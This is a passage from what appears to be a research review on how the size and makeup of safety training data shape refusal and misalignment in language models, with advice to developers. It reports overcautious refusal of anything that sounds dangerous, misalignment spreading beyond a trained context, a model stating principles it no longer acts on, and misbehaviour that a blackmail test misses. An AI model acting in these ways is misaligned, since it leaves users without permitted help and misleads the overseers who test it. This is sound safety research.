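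Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has strong tendencies. Li and colleagues argue that a language model can already recognize harmful content after pretraining, and that safety training mainly sets the threshold for refusing it. If so, the thousand or so examples at which the refusal curve levelled off are what it took to bring out an existing ability, and a model with different pretraining might need many more or far fewer. A phase transition is still possible, since in the Bayesian theory a prior only changes the critical dataset size. But the model's existing tendencies make it hard to compare the experiments with calculations for a network that starts without pretraining.

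Most of the experiments change the composition of the data as well as the amount. The main exceptions are the nine models by O'Brien and colleagues and the random samples by Li and colleagues, and in both, more data also meant more training. The one sharp reversal, in the ship experiments, followed a change in the data's composition.

One result does hint at separate solutions. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, misalignment stayed confined to quarantine mode in some runs and spread beyond it in others, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. This happened with most kinds of midtraining document. Averaging over such runs could hide abrupt changes, and most studies of safety data train too few models at each size to tell whether this happens.

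### What developers can do

The theory and the experiments both suggest counting the distinguishing examples in a dataset as well as the total. Developers first have to name a plausible spurious rule, such as refusing everything that sounds dangerous. Suppose a set of 20,000 refusal examples contains ten that contradict this rule. Developers could bring that number to about 100 by collecting 180,000 more examples of the same kind or by writing 90 new distinguishing ones. In the Bayesian account, the number needed for the switch rises only slowly with the size of the dataset, so the 90 should help about as much as the 180,000. If the *share* of distinguishing examples is what matters, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue for agents in mazes, only writing new distinguishing examples works. In both cases, the distinguishing examples should resemble the situations in which the model has to get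 the answer right.

Developers also benefit from checking for systematic errors before collecting more data, because raters' predictable mistakes increase in proportion to the dataset. Combining datasets that each look fine can also introduce errors, as happened in Tülu 3. Murray and colleagues built one tool that searches for prompts that wrongly trigger a behaviour, and another that traces the behaviour to the training examples behind it. Developers can then remove or balance those examples.

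Results at one dataset size give little basis for predicting results at the next. A team that had tested quarantine documents only up to 300 million tokens would have expected adding more to help. Training on random samples of several sizes, with a few runs at each and the same number of training steps, would show a trend if there is one. It can't rule out a sudden change at a larger size, so the final model needs its own tests.

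Those tests should measure what the model does when the rules conflict. The charter model could still explain its principles after it had largely stopped acting on them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the blackmail test while misbehaving elsewhere. Developers should repeat the tests after every later stage of training, since 164 examples undid the effect of 190 million tokens. The tests should also include situations unlike any in the training data, because developers can count distinguishing examples only for the spurious rules that someone has thought of.
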